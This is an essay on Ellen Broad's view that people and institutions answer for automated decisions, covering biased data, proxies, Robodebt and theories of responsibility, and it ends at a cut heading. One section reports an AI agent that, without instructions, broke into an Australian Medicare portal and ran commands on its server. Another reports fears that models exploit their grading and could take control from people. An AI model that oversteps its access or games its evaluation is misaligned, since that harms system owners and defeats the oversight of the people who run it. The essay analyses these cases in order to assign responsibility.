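# Ellen Broad on accountability and who decides how automated systems behave

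## Made by Humans and the choices inside an automated system

Ellen Broad is an Australian data policy specialist who writes about software that makes decisions about people. Her central claim is that people and institutions must answer for the results of such software because people choose its data, design and uses. She first studied law and English literature, according to Integrity 20's 2020 speaker biography, *Ellen Broad*, but her career has been in technology. In London she was Head of Policy at the Open Data Institute, which Tim Berners-Lee and Nigel Shadbolt founded, and she advised the environment secretary, Elizabeth Truss, on how 35 public bodies should publish their data. She returned to Australia in 2016. At Data61, the data science arm of the national research agency CSIRO, she led engineering and design work on standards that let people share their banking, energy and telecommunications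 records with companies of their choice. In 2019 she joined the Australian National University. By 2024 Claxton Speakers, an agency that books her talks, listed her as an associate professor in its School of Cybernetics.

Broad makes her argument most fully in *Made by Humans: The AI Condition* (2018), a book for general readers. The book has three parts. "Humans as Data" covers where information about people comes from, what prejudices it carries and who controls it. "Humans as designers" is about the people who build systems, with chapters on intelligibility, fairness, openness and diversity. "Making humans accountable" covers law and policy, including how to regulate the rule makers. This order suits her argument, because we need to know where people made a decision before we can ask who should answer for it.

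### What the word "algorithm" covers

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person, such as whether she gets a loan or a job interview. Some of this software follows rules that a programmer wrote by hand, and some uses machine learning, in which developers build software that finds patterns in past data (the training data) and uses them to predict new cases. Training produces a model, which is roughly a formula, and sets its many numbers.

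People call nearly all of this "the algorithm", and Broad thinks the word does harm. In a talk at the Adelaide Festival of Ideas, *In our own image*, given shortly before the book came out in 2018, she called it a suitcase word, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which people pack many meanings. It can refer to a computer program, an Excel spreadsheet, a statistical formula for credit risk or a pilot's pre-take-off checklist. Computer scientists usually use it more narrowly for a method of doing a common basic task, such as sorting a list, and a program combines many of these methods. Broad compared this to knitting, where the algorithm is the cable stitch and the program is the whole pattern for a jumper.

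This is more than a complaint about usage. Someone who hears that "the algorithm" turned her down has no idea what to ask next. If a checklist produced the answer, she can ask who wrote the items and why they carry the weights they do. If a trained model did, the useful questions are about the past cases it came from and what its builders told it to predict. Nor does a grand word imply a sophisticated machine: Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, used no machine learning at all. (Broad has a related objection to "AI" as a term in regulation.)

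The economist John Quiggin, in an extract from his review of *Made by Humans* for the magazine *Inside Story*, explained how the meaning of "algorithm" had shifted. For about a thousand years the word meant a formal procedure that leads to a solution anyone can verify, such as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A program that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend offers no such certainty. Quiggin pointed out that until recently people would have called it a model, and that statisticians have spent decades working out how models fail. One reader of his post had seen engineers use "algorithm" for a model of wear in electronics built from a sample of 45 units. The reader guessed that they did so because maths lessons teach that an algorithm is supposed to be correct.

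A person or institution is responsible for an outcome when it is rightly attributed to them. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a court or a regulator, and someone can be responsible for a harm without ever having to account for it. The duty to account often falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, which may not have built it. Outsiders can hold a deployer to that duty only with some transparency, meaning disclosure that a system is in use, what data it relies on, how it works and where it fails. Intelligibility, which is separate from transparency, is whether the people affected by the system or in charge of it can understand why it gave its result. Contestability means that an affected person has a practical way to have a decision reviewed and corrected.

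### Choosing what to record

Broad opens the first part of the book with the six-word story often attributed to Ernest Hemingway, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn." She treats it as a data set with three entries: something is for sale, it is a pair of baby shoes, and nobody has worn them. Most readers infer that a baby has died, but the entries could just as well describe an unwanted present, or Ugg boots a relative bought for a child in one of the hottest towns in Australia.

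She then imagines an investigator who tries to settle the matter by collecting more data, eventually from the seller's rubbish. The investigator counts wine bottles, takes them as evidence of grief, and overlooks an empty tin of baby formula in the same bin. In Broad's ending, the shoes just did not fit. Because the case is invented, it is not evidence of how often analysts make this mistake, but it does illustrate how the mistake can happen. The investigator's first guess determined which new facts looked relevant, and each of those facts then made the guess look better supported.

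Real data sets have gaps of the same origin. Broad once worked with British government statisticians on nearly thirty years of household food diaries from the National Food Survey, which began during the Second World War. The survey had no questions about alcohol until the early 1990s, or about eating out until the mid-1990s. Its present managers suspect that their predecessors expected housewives to fill in the diaries and assumed that these women neither drank nor knew what their husbands drank. A history of drinking at home based on the diaries would partly reflect the assumptions of the people who drafted the form.

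Still, the survey's designers worked hard to cover the whole country and to ask everyone the same questions at the same time of year. An analyst today might instead use supermarket loyalty-card records, which are far cheaper. But those records cover only cardholders' purchases, and they don't show whether the buyer ate the food, served it at a party or threw it away.

Broad uses Google Flu Trends as an example of how that trade can go wrong. In 2008 Google researchers proposed to estimate the spread of flu from people's searches, and early results suggested that they could do so up to two weeks sooner than traditional tracking. At the peak of the 2013 season in the United States, the estimates were out by 140 per cent, which made them about 2.4 times the true figure. Google later closed the service quietly. More searches would not have solved the problem that a healthy person who is worried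 about flu can type the same words as a person who has it.

Some people are also missing from the data altogether. In Gaffney (2021), *Taking responsibility for our creations*, a podcast interview, Broad gave the example of a system that learns who needs heart surgery from the records of people who have had it. Those records leave out patients who could not afford the operation or whose doctors dismissed their symptoms, so the system will identify need based only on the patients who received surgery.

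### Choosing the labels

Training data usually needs labels, which are the answers a model learns from. Broad's main case is ChestXray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released it in 2017, hoping that institutions would use it to teach computers to detect disease. Software produced the labels by searching radiologists' written reports for the names of conditions.

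Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist and machine learning researcher in Adelaide, checked a random sample of 18 images labelled "atelectasis", a partial or complete collapse of the lung, and found that 7 of the labels were wrong. That is 39 per cent, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reprints a figure from his blog with red boxes for wrong labels and orange boxes for doubtful ones, so even the checking required judgement. He then examined 130 images for each condition, and for some conditions the labels were again much less accurate than the NIH had reported.

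His later paper, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), drew on about 700 images from ChestXray14 and a second collection, and it supports the earlier finding. According to AuntMinnie's *Study*, a report in the radiology trade press, the share of ChestXray14 images with a given label that really showed the condition was typically quite low, even after he allowed for ordinary disagreement between radiologists.

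Carelessness does not explain most of this. The important choice was to treat words from a radiologist's report as a description of the X-ray. A radiologist writes for a colleague who is treating the patient, and may mention a condition that both already know about from a CT scan but that the X-ray cannot establish. Pneumonia, for example, often looks the same as atelectasis on an X-ray, so doctors need other information to tell them apart. A label taken from a report can therefore be true of the patient but useless for teaching a machine what to look for in the image.

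The chest drains were more alarming. Pneumothorax is air in the space around the lung, and doctors treat it by inserting a tube to let the air out. Some of the images labelled as pneumothorax already showed the tube. A model could do well on such data by detecting tubes, but it would then miss the condition in a new patient who had no tube yet. Oakden-Rayner feared, based on the make-up of the data, that models were learning to do this. No one had observed the failure in a clinic, but a developer without medical training would have had no reason to suspect it.

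In her Adelaide talk, Broad described a similar mistake about people. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had trained a system to predict sexual orientation from dating profile photographs, all of white people, and linked the result to theories about hormones and face shape. Google researchers then reached roughly similar accuracy without images or machine learning by asking people whether they wore make-up or glasses or had a beard. The original system's predictions may have been better than chance, but its makers had misunderstood what it was detecting.

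### Choosing what to predict

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what the designers want to know, as flu searches did for flu. The choice of proxy is often the most consequential one in an automated system, because a poor proxy can do damage even when the data are complete and the predictions accurate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two patients have the same illnesses, equally severe. The first lives near a hospital, sees specialists regularly and costs the health system A$6,000 a year. The second cannot easily get time off work, misses appointments and costs A$4,000. A health service has one place in a programme of extra care, and it buys software that ranks patients by their predicted cost for the next year. If the predictions are exactly right, the first patient gets the place, although both need it equally. If cost rises in proportion to illness, the second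 patient would have to be one and a half times as sick as the first to rank equally. Extra care also costs money, so next year's records may show an even wider gap, and a developer who retrains the software on them will build that gap into its predictions.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this pattern in a commercial product that affected millions of patients in the United States. They compared Black and White patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The software predicted health-care costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on White ones because access to care was unequal. They calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving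 additional help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Broad told this story to Gaffney and described the mechanism correctly, including the feedback loop, but she got the setting wrong. She said the software triaged patients as they arrived at an emergency department and ranked White patients above several other ethnic groups. The study compared Black patients with White ones, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that health systems used the software to pick out patients with complex needs for "high-risk care management". These programmes have a limited number of places, which is why the ranking mattered so much. If anything, the correction makes the case fit her argument better, because whoever chose cost as a proxy for need had time to question that choice.

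Obermeyer and colleagues noted that cost looks like an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* goes further and argues that the model would have passed a conventional evaluation, because cost is a reliable, well-measured quantity. The remedy was for designers to predict a more direct measure of medical need instead of cost, which improves both accuracy and fairness.

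### Choosing how much error to accept, and where to use the result

Every predictive system makes mistakes. A false positive is an alarm when nothing is wrong, and a false negative is a case the system misses. If the system is looking for collapsed lungs, a false positive may lead to another scan for a healthy patient, while a false negative may lead to a sick patient being sent home. Most systems produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger action. A lower threshold catches more collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms. Data alone can't determine the right threshold, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. One of the failures Quiggin took from Broad's book was that some designers hadn't even considered the difference between false positives and false negatives.

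A single accuracy figure can also hide which people a system gets wrong. In her Adelaide talk, Broad described a beauty contest judged by a machine, which had more than 6,000 entries. Many people from India and China entered, but nearly all of the 44 winners were white because the training photographs contained few faces like theirs. Broad also described how the researcher Joy Buolamwini found that most commercial face recognition software could identify her face only when she held up a white mask. Software that performs poorly on dark-skinned women can still have high average accuracy if its test set contains few of them.

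The organisation that deploys a system, rather than its builder, often decides how to use the result. In recruitment, Broad approves of Applied, a British start-up whose software removes identifying details from CVs and shuffles their order so that tired reviewers compare candidates more fairly. The reviewers still decide whom to hire. She is much more critical of systems that score a candidate's smiles and eye contact in a video interview. The scores reflect somebody's idea of how a good candidate behaves, and they can count against the many neurodivergent people who avoid eye contact, even for jobs where it makes no difference. Both products automate part of hiring, but only the video scoring replaces human judgement of the candidate with a machine's output.

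Having a person make the final decision may be less of a safeguard than it seems. Broad uses the phrase "blind reliance" for how easily people believe and follow what a computer produces, according to a review of the book by AACE, an association for computing in education. In Adelaide, she also gave a statistical reason for caution: it is easier to predict how a population will behave than what one member of it will do. An organisation that applies a pattern found across thousands of people to one individual has made another choice, perhaps without noticing.

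### The objection that people are biased too

Quiggin found Broad persuasive on her main point, which in his words is that AI "can obscure human agency but not replace it". Decisions that people attribute to a machine reflect choices its designers made, carefully or otherwise.

Some readers of his post were not persuaded. One, signing as DD, argued that Broad offered no real alternative, because human judgement is just another kind of modelling, an informal one that avoids the hard questions about evidence. Quiggin replied that this was unfair to Broad. He wrote that informal reasoning need not avoid those questions, and that the "massive evasion" comes from people who say "the computer says X" as if that were a good reason for believing X. A later commenter went further than DD, arguing that people make gut decisions all the time, often based on someone's skin colour or accent, and that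 intuition is little more than a model trained over a lifetime. Another recalled a study in which parole boards refused more prisoners late in the day, when the members were tired.

Quiggin's reply works against DD but does not refute the later version. It shows that a person can give reasons where a bare printout cannot, but leaves open whether the person's decisions are fairer. That is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between tasks. The health-cost study favours software in one respect, because researchers could measure a single product's bias by running it over patient records, which would be very hard to do with the private hunches of thousands of clinicians. But one poor choice of proxy also reached millions of patients at once, far more than any single prejudiced clinician could reach.

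Broad's claim about where decisions are made holds whether a machine does better or worse than the person it replaces. She does not assume that people are better judges, and told Gaffney that bias in recruitment is "in us" and that no software will remove it.

In the same 2021 interview, Broad said she could not think of a single example of a machine alone performing at the level of human practitioners. There is now such an example in medicine. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science*, which Microsoft AI described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On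 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. A hospital that adopts such a system still has to decide which patients it will assess, what it may spend on tests and which kind of mistake is worse. If the hospital orders its waiting list by past cost, the patient with costs of A$4,000 a year stays at the back, however good the system is at diagnosis.

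## Responsibility when a machine makes the decision

In their 2021 interview, Gaffney read Broad a claim by the US Secretary of the Air Force that the service had for the first time deployed AI algorithms "to a live operational kill chain". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. Broad had not seen the article the claim came from, but she doubted that the Air Force had handed over the whole chain. The software might only have confirmed some GPS coordinates, she suggested, and people would still have chosen to launch the mission, picked the target and judged whether the attack had worked. If senior officers insisted that they had left everything to a machine, she said, "even that decision to delegate is a human decision."

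Broad's guess about the Air Force could be wrong, and guesses like it get riskier as machines improve. Her argument about responsibility is based on her remark about delegation, which doesn't depend on the guess.

### The delegation argument

Broad does not set the argument out in steps. This is a reconstruction from her interviews, talks and book:

1. People decide whether to hand a decision to software, which parts of it to hand over and how to check the results.
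2. They could have decided otherwise.
3. Whoever has that control answers for the result.
4. So some person or institution answers for the result of every automated decision.

The decisions that shape an automated system include choices about data and design, and also choices to stop doing something. Broad's example is Robodebt, where people decided to drop a check as well as to install the software. Government staff previously had to verify a debt before sending a notice. Under the scheme, the software could send tens of thousands of letters a week, and the recipients had to show that the sums were wrong.

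The phrase "answers for" can mean several things. Suppose a delivery van's worn brakes fail and the van hits a parked car. The brakes caused the crash, but the mechanic who skipped the inspection is responsible for it. The firm is accountable to the transport regulator, which can demand its maintenance records and suspend its licence. The firm may also be legally liable for the damage, meaning a court can make it pay even if no manager did anything wrong.

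Software can cause harm, just as brakes can. Kroll (2020) adds in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that calling for accountability means little until we know who must answer, to whom and for what. Broad's premises support only a conclusion about responsibility. Whether anyone has to explain a harm or pay for it depends on courts, regulators and contracts. In 2018, Broad told an audience in Adelaide that the technology sector lacked accountability.

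### The engineer and his managers

In that talk, *In our own image*, Broad described the case of James Liang, an engineer behind Volkswagen's emissions software. The software detected when a car was being tested and made it appear to meet emissions limits that it exceeded on the road. Liang said he had done what his bosses told him, and his lawyer spoke of misguided loyalty to an employer. He was still the first person convicted in the affair.

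Broad used the case to show that "I only wrote the code" is a poor defence. She also noted that Liang was one of very few people convicted, and thought this had something to do with his lack of seniority. German courts later convicted more senior people, including Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, who got a suspended sentence in 2023. Liang knew what the software was for, so he was responsible for his part in the deception, but he did not run the company or decide which cars it sold. If responsibility follows control, his superiors had at least as much of it, and the order in which prosecutors reached people is little help in deciding how to divide it.

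Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), a review by a researcher at Broad's own school, draws together other people's studies of how much someone in Liang's position could change. One study found that software engineers could spot a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist but lacked the power to fix them. They could propose a technical change, argue that the harm would hurt the business, refuse the work, take legal action or organise with colleagues. Many did nothing because they could not afford to lose the job, feared being blacklisted or needed the job to keep their visa. Strict hierarchies made it hard to object, and some people also found it hard in a friendly office.

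Staff do have some smaller powers. An engineer can document her component's known flaws before she passes it on, and a customer can require such records in a contract. Ruster's review describes kinds of obstacles but does not measure how common they are. Still, it weakens the premise that people could have decided otherwise, at least for junior staff. An engineer who would have to leave the country if she refused a task did have a choice, but refusing would have harmed her far more than the executive who set the task.

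Liang at least understood what he was building. In large projects, perhaps nobody understands enough. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed this as the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). We normally blame people for a harm if they helped to cause it and were at fault, through intention or carelessness. But a harm from a big computer system can come from the way many people's work fits together. If each of them did a tolerable job, nobody meets both conditions, even though the organisation could have avoided the harm.

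Kroll's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which the European Space Agency launched on 4 June 1996. After 37 seconds, a routine tried to store a number in a format too small to hold it, and crashed. The backup was running the same calculation as the main system, so both failed. The rocket swerved and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The routine was needed only to keep the rocket balanced on the ground, but engineers had left it running after lift-off in case of a short delay to the launch. Programmers, designers, test engineers and project managers could all have caught the fault, but each group had looked only at its own part.

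The best reply to the many-hands problem is to settle who will answer for harm before anything goes wrong. Kroll suggests making leaders explicitly responsible for what their teams produce, which gives them a reason to look for problems that fall between teams. He also doubts that the lack of a guilty individual was a failure in the Ariane case, since the agency was certainly responsible and engineering practice changed considerably afterwards. Nissenbaum's own remedies included strict liability, under which producers pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault. Broad's answer is similar but less detailed. She told Gaffney that responsibility belongs with organisations and societies, and that leaving it with individuals is a mistake. The many-hands problem is therefore serious for anyone who expects to find a culprit behind every harm, but much less so for Broad, because her conclusion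 allows an institution to be held responsible.

### Blaming the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but official accounts focused on the operators' errors. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

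Elish does not deny that people are responsible, but an institution can easily satisfy a demand for a responsible person by naming the wrong one. Kroll makes a similar point about accidents with autonomous systems, which investigators often blame on "human error" even when the human had little meaningful control.

The reply is to ask whether the operator really had control, meaning the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. A caseworker who has to approve 200 automated decisions a day is in a poor position to stop a bad one, and the manager who set that number has more control over the errors than she does. This reply follows from the reconstructed argument, but Broad does not spell it out. Her remark about Liang's seniority comes closest, though Liang is an imperfect example of a crumple zone because he knew about the cheating.

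### Machines that nobody can predict

Many hands and crumple zones make the responsible party hard to find, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes there isn't one. He began with the ordinary rule that people are responsible only if they had control, which requires that they knew enough about what would happen and could have acted differently. A machine that learns while in use changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict, even in principle, what it will do. Matthias concluded that holding either of them responsible would be unjust. Society could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm they do.

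This concerns the weakest step in the delegation argument. A person who has full control over whether to use a machine can still have very little control over what it then does, so it isn't obvious that she must answer for the result.

People are responsible for harms they could not foresee in detail if they knew what kind of risk they were taking. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he could have decided not to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because we trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A company that releases a machine knowing that it cannot predict the machine's behaviour has made a similar choice. Tracing is a standard idea in philosophy and not Broad's own, although her line about delegation lends itself to it. She comes closest to it when she compares the problem to kitchen knives. A parent who knows that a knife can hurt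 a toddler gives a warning and also takes responsibility for keeping the knife somewhere safe.

Tracing doesn't close the gap completely. If a company had good reason to think a risk was tiny, took sensible precautions and was unlucky, it is hard to say that anyone deserves blame. Matthias may be right about blame in some cases, but a society can still choose to hold the company accountable by legally requiring it to explain itself and compensate the victims, as it does under strict liability.

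### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, writes that the agent was trying to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines as part of a mundane internal test.

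Documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November give more details, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) presents as a timeline. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried, and failed, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregate figures. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

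Nobody had told the agent to do any of this. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* (2026) said the model had acted "of its own volition". OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). In the same article, Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, called it "a bit disingenuous" to describe the behaviour as misaligned because, she said, developers program the models to overcome obstacles. Broad had a similar complaint about the Air Force announcement, that talk of what the AI has done makes it easy to overlook the points at which people are still accountable.

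It helps to take the episode apart and ask who controlled each piece of it.

| Part of the episode | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Giving the agent its task, its web access and fewer safeguards than public models have | OpenAI |
| Breaking into the portal | Nobody directly; the agent did it without instructions |
| Monitoring the agent | OpenAI, whose security team had documented the breach by 12 August |
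| Telling the Australian government | OpenAI, which emailed on 10 September |
| Securing the portal and reading reports of flaws in it | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |

The break-in itself is the only part that nobody controlled directly. Holding OpenAI responsible for it means tracing it back to the decisions in the first row, which works only if the company knew, or should have known, that something of this kind might happen. The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI began reviewing its agents' behaviour after some of them attacked several platforms during tests in July, which was too late to serve as a warning about June. But the company had already fitted safeguards to its public models, which it would have been unlikely to do if it thought a model without them was harmless.

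Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI could easily have prevented such hacks, such as by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That remedy seems too strong, because an agent looking up public spending figures needs some web access. But OpenAI could have limited the sites the agent could reach, or had someone watch for attempts to get round a refusal. If such steps would have prevented the break-in, then by Broad's argument OpenAI is responsible for it through a failure of care. There is no evidence in the record that the company meant it to happen.

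Responsibility for the delay is easier to assign. OpenAI took almost two months to notice the breach, in a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and about another month to report it. Stone accepts that the software did things its creators had not intended, but still holds OpenAI responsible for telling the government once it knew. There is no responsibility gap here, because writing to a government is an ordinary task for people. Services Australia also bears some responsibility. The email sat in an inbox for public tip-offs for almost 36 hours before anyone saw it, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

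Blaine Hattie, a lawyer whom Information Age consulted, called AI agents "a poor fit" for criminal offences such as unauthorised access to data. An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot have intent or knowledge in law. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had that intent or knowledge, which is very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

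The government has since proposed a way around this problem. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an official review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then examine the company's precautions without having to prove a guilty mind behind the break-in itself. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. He did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

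### Fears of superintelligence

No one directly controlled the Medicare agent during one night's work. Some researchers fear a permanent loss of control to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the full range of human mental abilities. In *Ghosts in the machine*, Broad (2021) wrote that the time when many people saw this as one of the greatest threats to humanity seemed like "another era". She was reviewing *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, in which the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that superintelligence was decades away, if it was possible at all.

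Larson made the forecast. He held that existing methods produce only narrow systems, which fail when the context changes, and that no such method could lead to general intelligence. He thought machines would first have to master abduction, the kind of inspired guess a detective makes to explain a few clues. One of his examples was the sentence "the box is in the pen". Google Translate translated "pen" as a writing instrument, whereas a person knows that a box won't fit inside one and thinks of an enclosure.

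Broad found much of this convincing, but she thought Larson had left out the people. The same software turned "she is a doctor" into "he", because male doctors were more common in the text it had learned from. Larson said almost nothing about such errors and described bias as a worry that had "become trendy". Broad thought he had reduced the subject to whether engineers had the right tools, and neglected the data they used and their ability to manage what they built. She also returned to *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1921 play about a robot revolt, which Larson had cited. In her reading, the robots' makers spend the last hours before their defeat asking what they had done to cause it.

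Larson's technical forecast is out of date. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by writing proofs in ordinary language. Models of the same kind also write software and translate between languages, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that current methods can't get beyond narrow systems. Superintelligence as he defines it may still be in the future, but his reason for placing it decades away no longer holds. Broad's criticism of his book still stands because it never depended on the forecast.

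Her phrase "another era" is also dated. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warns of a serious risk that AI systems will take control from people. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who did early work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has since warned that superintelligence may arrive much sooner than he once thought, and that we do not know how to control it.

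Broad had objected to an earlier set of warnings on other grounds. She told Gaffney that while she was writing her book in 2017 and 2018, it angered her to hear Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos say how worried they were about AI, as though nobody could do anything about it. She said people try to fix something once they decide it is a problem, but these men seemed to accept no responsibility of their own. Her criticism is a little unfair to Musk, who urged American state governors to regulate AI in 2017. It doesn't apply at all to Christiano, who has spent much of his career working on the problem he warns about.

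The delegation argument addresses who is responsible for a system, whereas Christiano and Hinton worry about losing control of it. Suppose a company releases a system and later finds that it can't shut it down. The people who released it are responsible for what follows because they could have decided otherwise, even if they are now powerless to stop it. But knowing whom to blame would not help anyone regain control. The argument is more useful before the release, when the company can still test, restrict or abandon the system, and those in charge know they will have to answer for their choice. Holding them to account still requires a court or regulator with the power to impose consequences, and there might not be one after a takeover.

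## Transparency and the ability to challenge a decision

Courts and regulators can act only on the automated decisions they hear about, and they usually hear about them from the people affected. To complain, a person needs to know that software was involved, what it did with their details and where to object. Much of what Ellen Broad asks for would help people find this out.

### Patent medicines

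In her 2018 Adelaide talk, Broad compared AI products with the medicines on sale at the start of the twentieth century. Newspapers advertised Lydia Pinkham's Vegetable Compound as having cured more women than any other medicine in the world, and Warner's Safe Cure as a remedy for diabetes and all diseases of the kidneys and liver. Then the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams published a detailed exposé of what such medicines contained. Broad said that Pinkham's compound was almost pure alcohol (it was closer to 20 per cent) and that a dose of a fig syrup for babies had more alcohol than a full-strength beer.

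Broad thought sellers of AI had much the same freedom. A company could claim that its recruitment software was more accurate and less biased than any human panel without having to show how it had judged accuracy, what data it had used or where the software failed. She wanted AI to come with the equivalent of the information supplied with a prescription, which lists the medicine's ingredients, its side effects and the condition it treats.

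For software that ranks job applicants, an invented label might read: "Trained on one retailer's hiring records from 2015 to 2020; agreed with the retailer's recruiters in 80 per cent of test cases; not tested on applicants over 60." An employer could learn a good deal from that. The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with past recruiters, who may have been prejudiced, not whether the people they hired were good at the job.

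A product can be accurately labelled and still not work. In the United States, a 1906 law made manufacturers declare alcohol, opium and some other drugs on the packet, but they did not have to prove that a new medicine worked until 1962. Broad was asking for more than labels. She also mentioned construction and aviation, where people expect good practice as well as disclosure.

She also advised her listeners to be curious about how a system works, refuse to take its decisions at face value, ask questions and, most importantly, demand explanations. She admitted that explaining a decision is hard for people as well as for machines.

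### Code, reasons and a different answer

Most of this material concerns transparency and intelligibility. When Broad discusses Robodebt, she talks about people challenging their debts and does not use "contestability", a general term in law and technology policy.

An invented case shows why the ability to challenge a decision needs separate attention from transparency. A letting agency uses software to screen tenants, and the software rejects a nurse. The agency has published the program's code, but the nurse can't read it, and an engineer who could would learn how the program treats an eviction but not whether the nurse has one on file. When she asks for an explanation, the agency truthfully tells her that the software rejected her because of an eviction in 2019, but that eviction belongs to another woman with the same name.

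The nurse now knows exactly what went wrong, but she still has no flat. Someone with the authority to overrule the software needs to review her evidence before the flat goes to somebody else. The published code may help experts find faults that affect every applicant, and the explanation told her which fact to dispute, but neither obliges the agency to change its decision.

Many explanations are worse than the one she got. A trained model can combine hundreds of factors in ways nobody could put into a sentence, so developers often use a second, simpler program to approximate its reasons. The approximation may match the model's result but give the wrong reason for it, naming a person's income when her postcode made the difference. An accurate explanation can also mislead. In the health-cost case, a hospital could have correctly told a patient that her risk score was low, and she would not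 have guessed that the score measured spending instead of sickness.

This is a serious objection to relying on explanations, but a weaker one to contestability, because a reviewer who decides the case afresh doesn't need to know how the software reached its result. In the nurse's case, the court's eviction records settle the question. Predictions are harder to review. If software rates a prisoner as likely to reoffend, no document can prove what he will do next year, so the reviewer can correct errors in his file but must then make her own prediction.

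### How Robodebt produced a debt

The Robodebt calculation was simple enough to explain in a paragraph. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare payments service. The tax office held a figure for their annual earnings. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) explain in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the software compared the two sets of records to look for overpayments. To do so, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

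Suppose that a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing in the other 13. While she is out of work she draws a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, and she correctly reports that she has no earnings. Suppose also that a recipient may earn A$200 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. (All these figures are invented.)

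Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, though she did not earn that amount in any of them. On A$1,000 she would lose half of A$800, or A$400, and be entitled to only A$200.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
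| Benefit due on the averaged figure | not claimed | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,200, although she owes nothing. The average also understates her earnings while she was in work, but this doesn't help her because she wasn't claiming benefits then. Averaging gives the right answer for someone on the same wage all year, but not for people with casual or seasonal work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

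According to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the department then collected the money by deducting it from the payments of people still on benefits and requiring former recipients to enter a repayment arrangement. If former recipients did not respond, it brought in debt collectors, and it could also take their tax refunds.

The scheme began with pilots in 2015. Victoria Legal Aid represented a recipient, Deanna Amato, in a test case in the Federal Court. In late 2019 the government conceded in that case that a debt based on averaging was not valid. The scheme ended in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000. Ministers had promised billions of dollars in savings, but Murray and colleagues report that the scheme cost the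 government about A$565 million.

### Who had to do the checking

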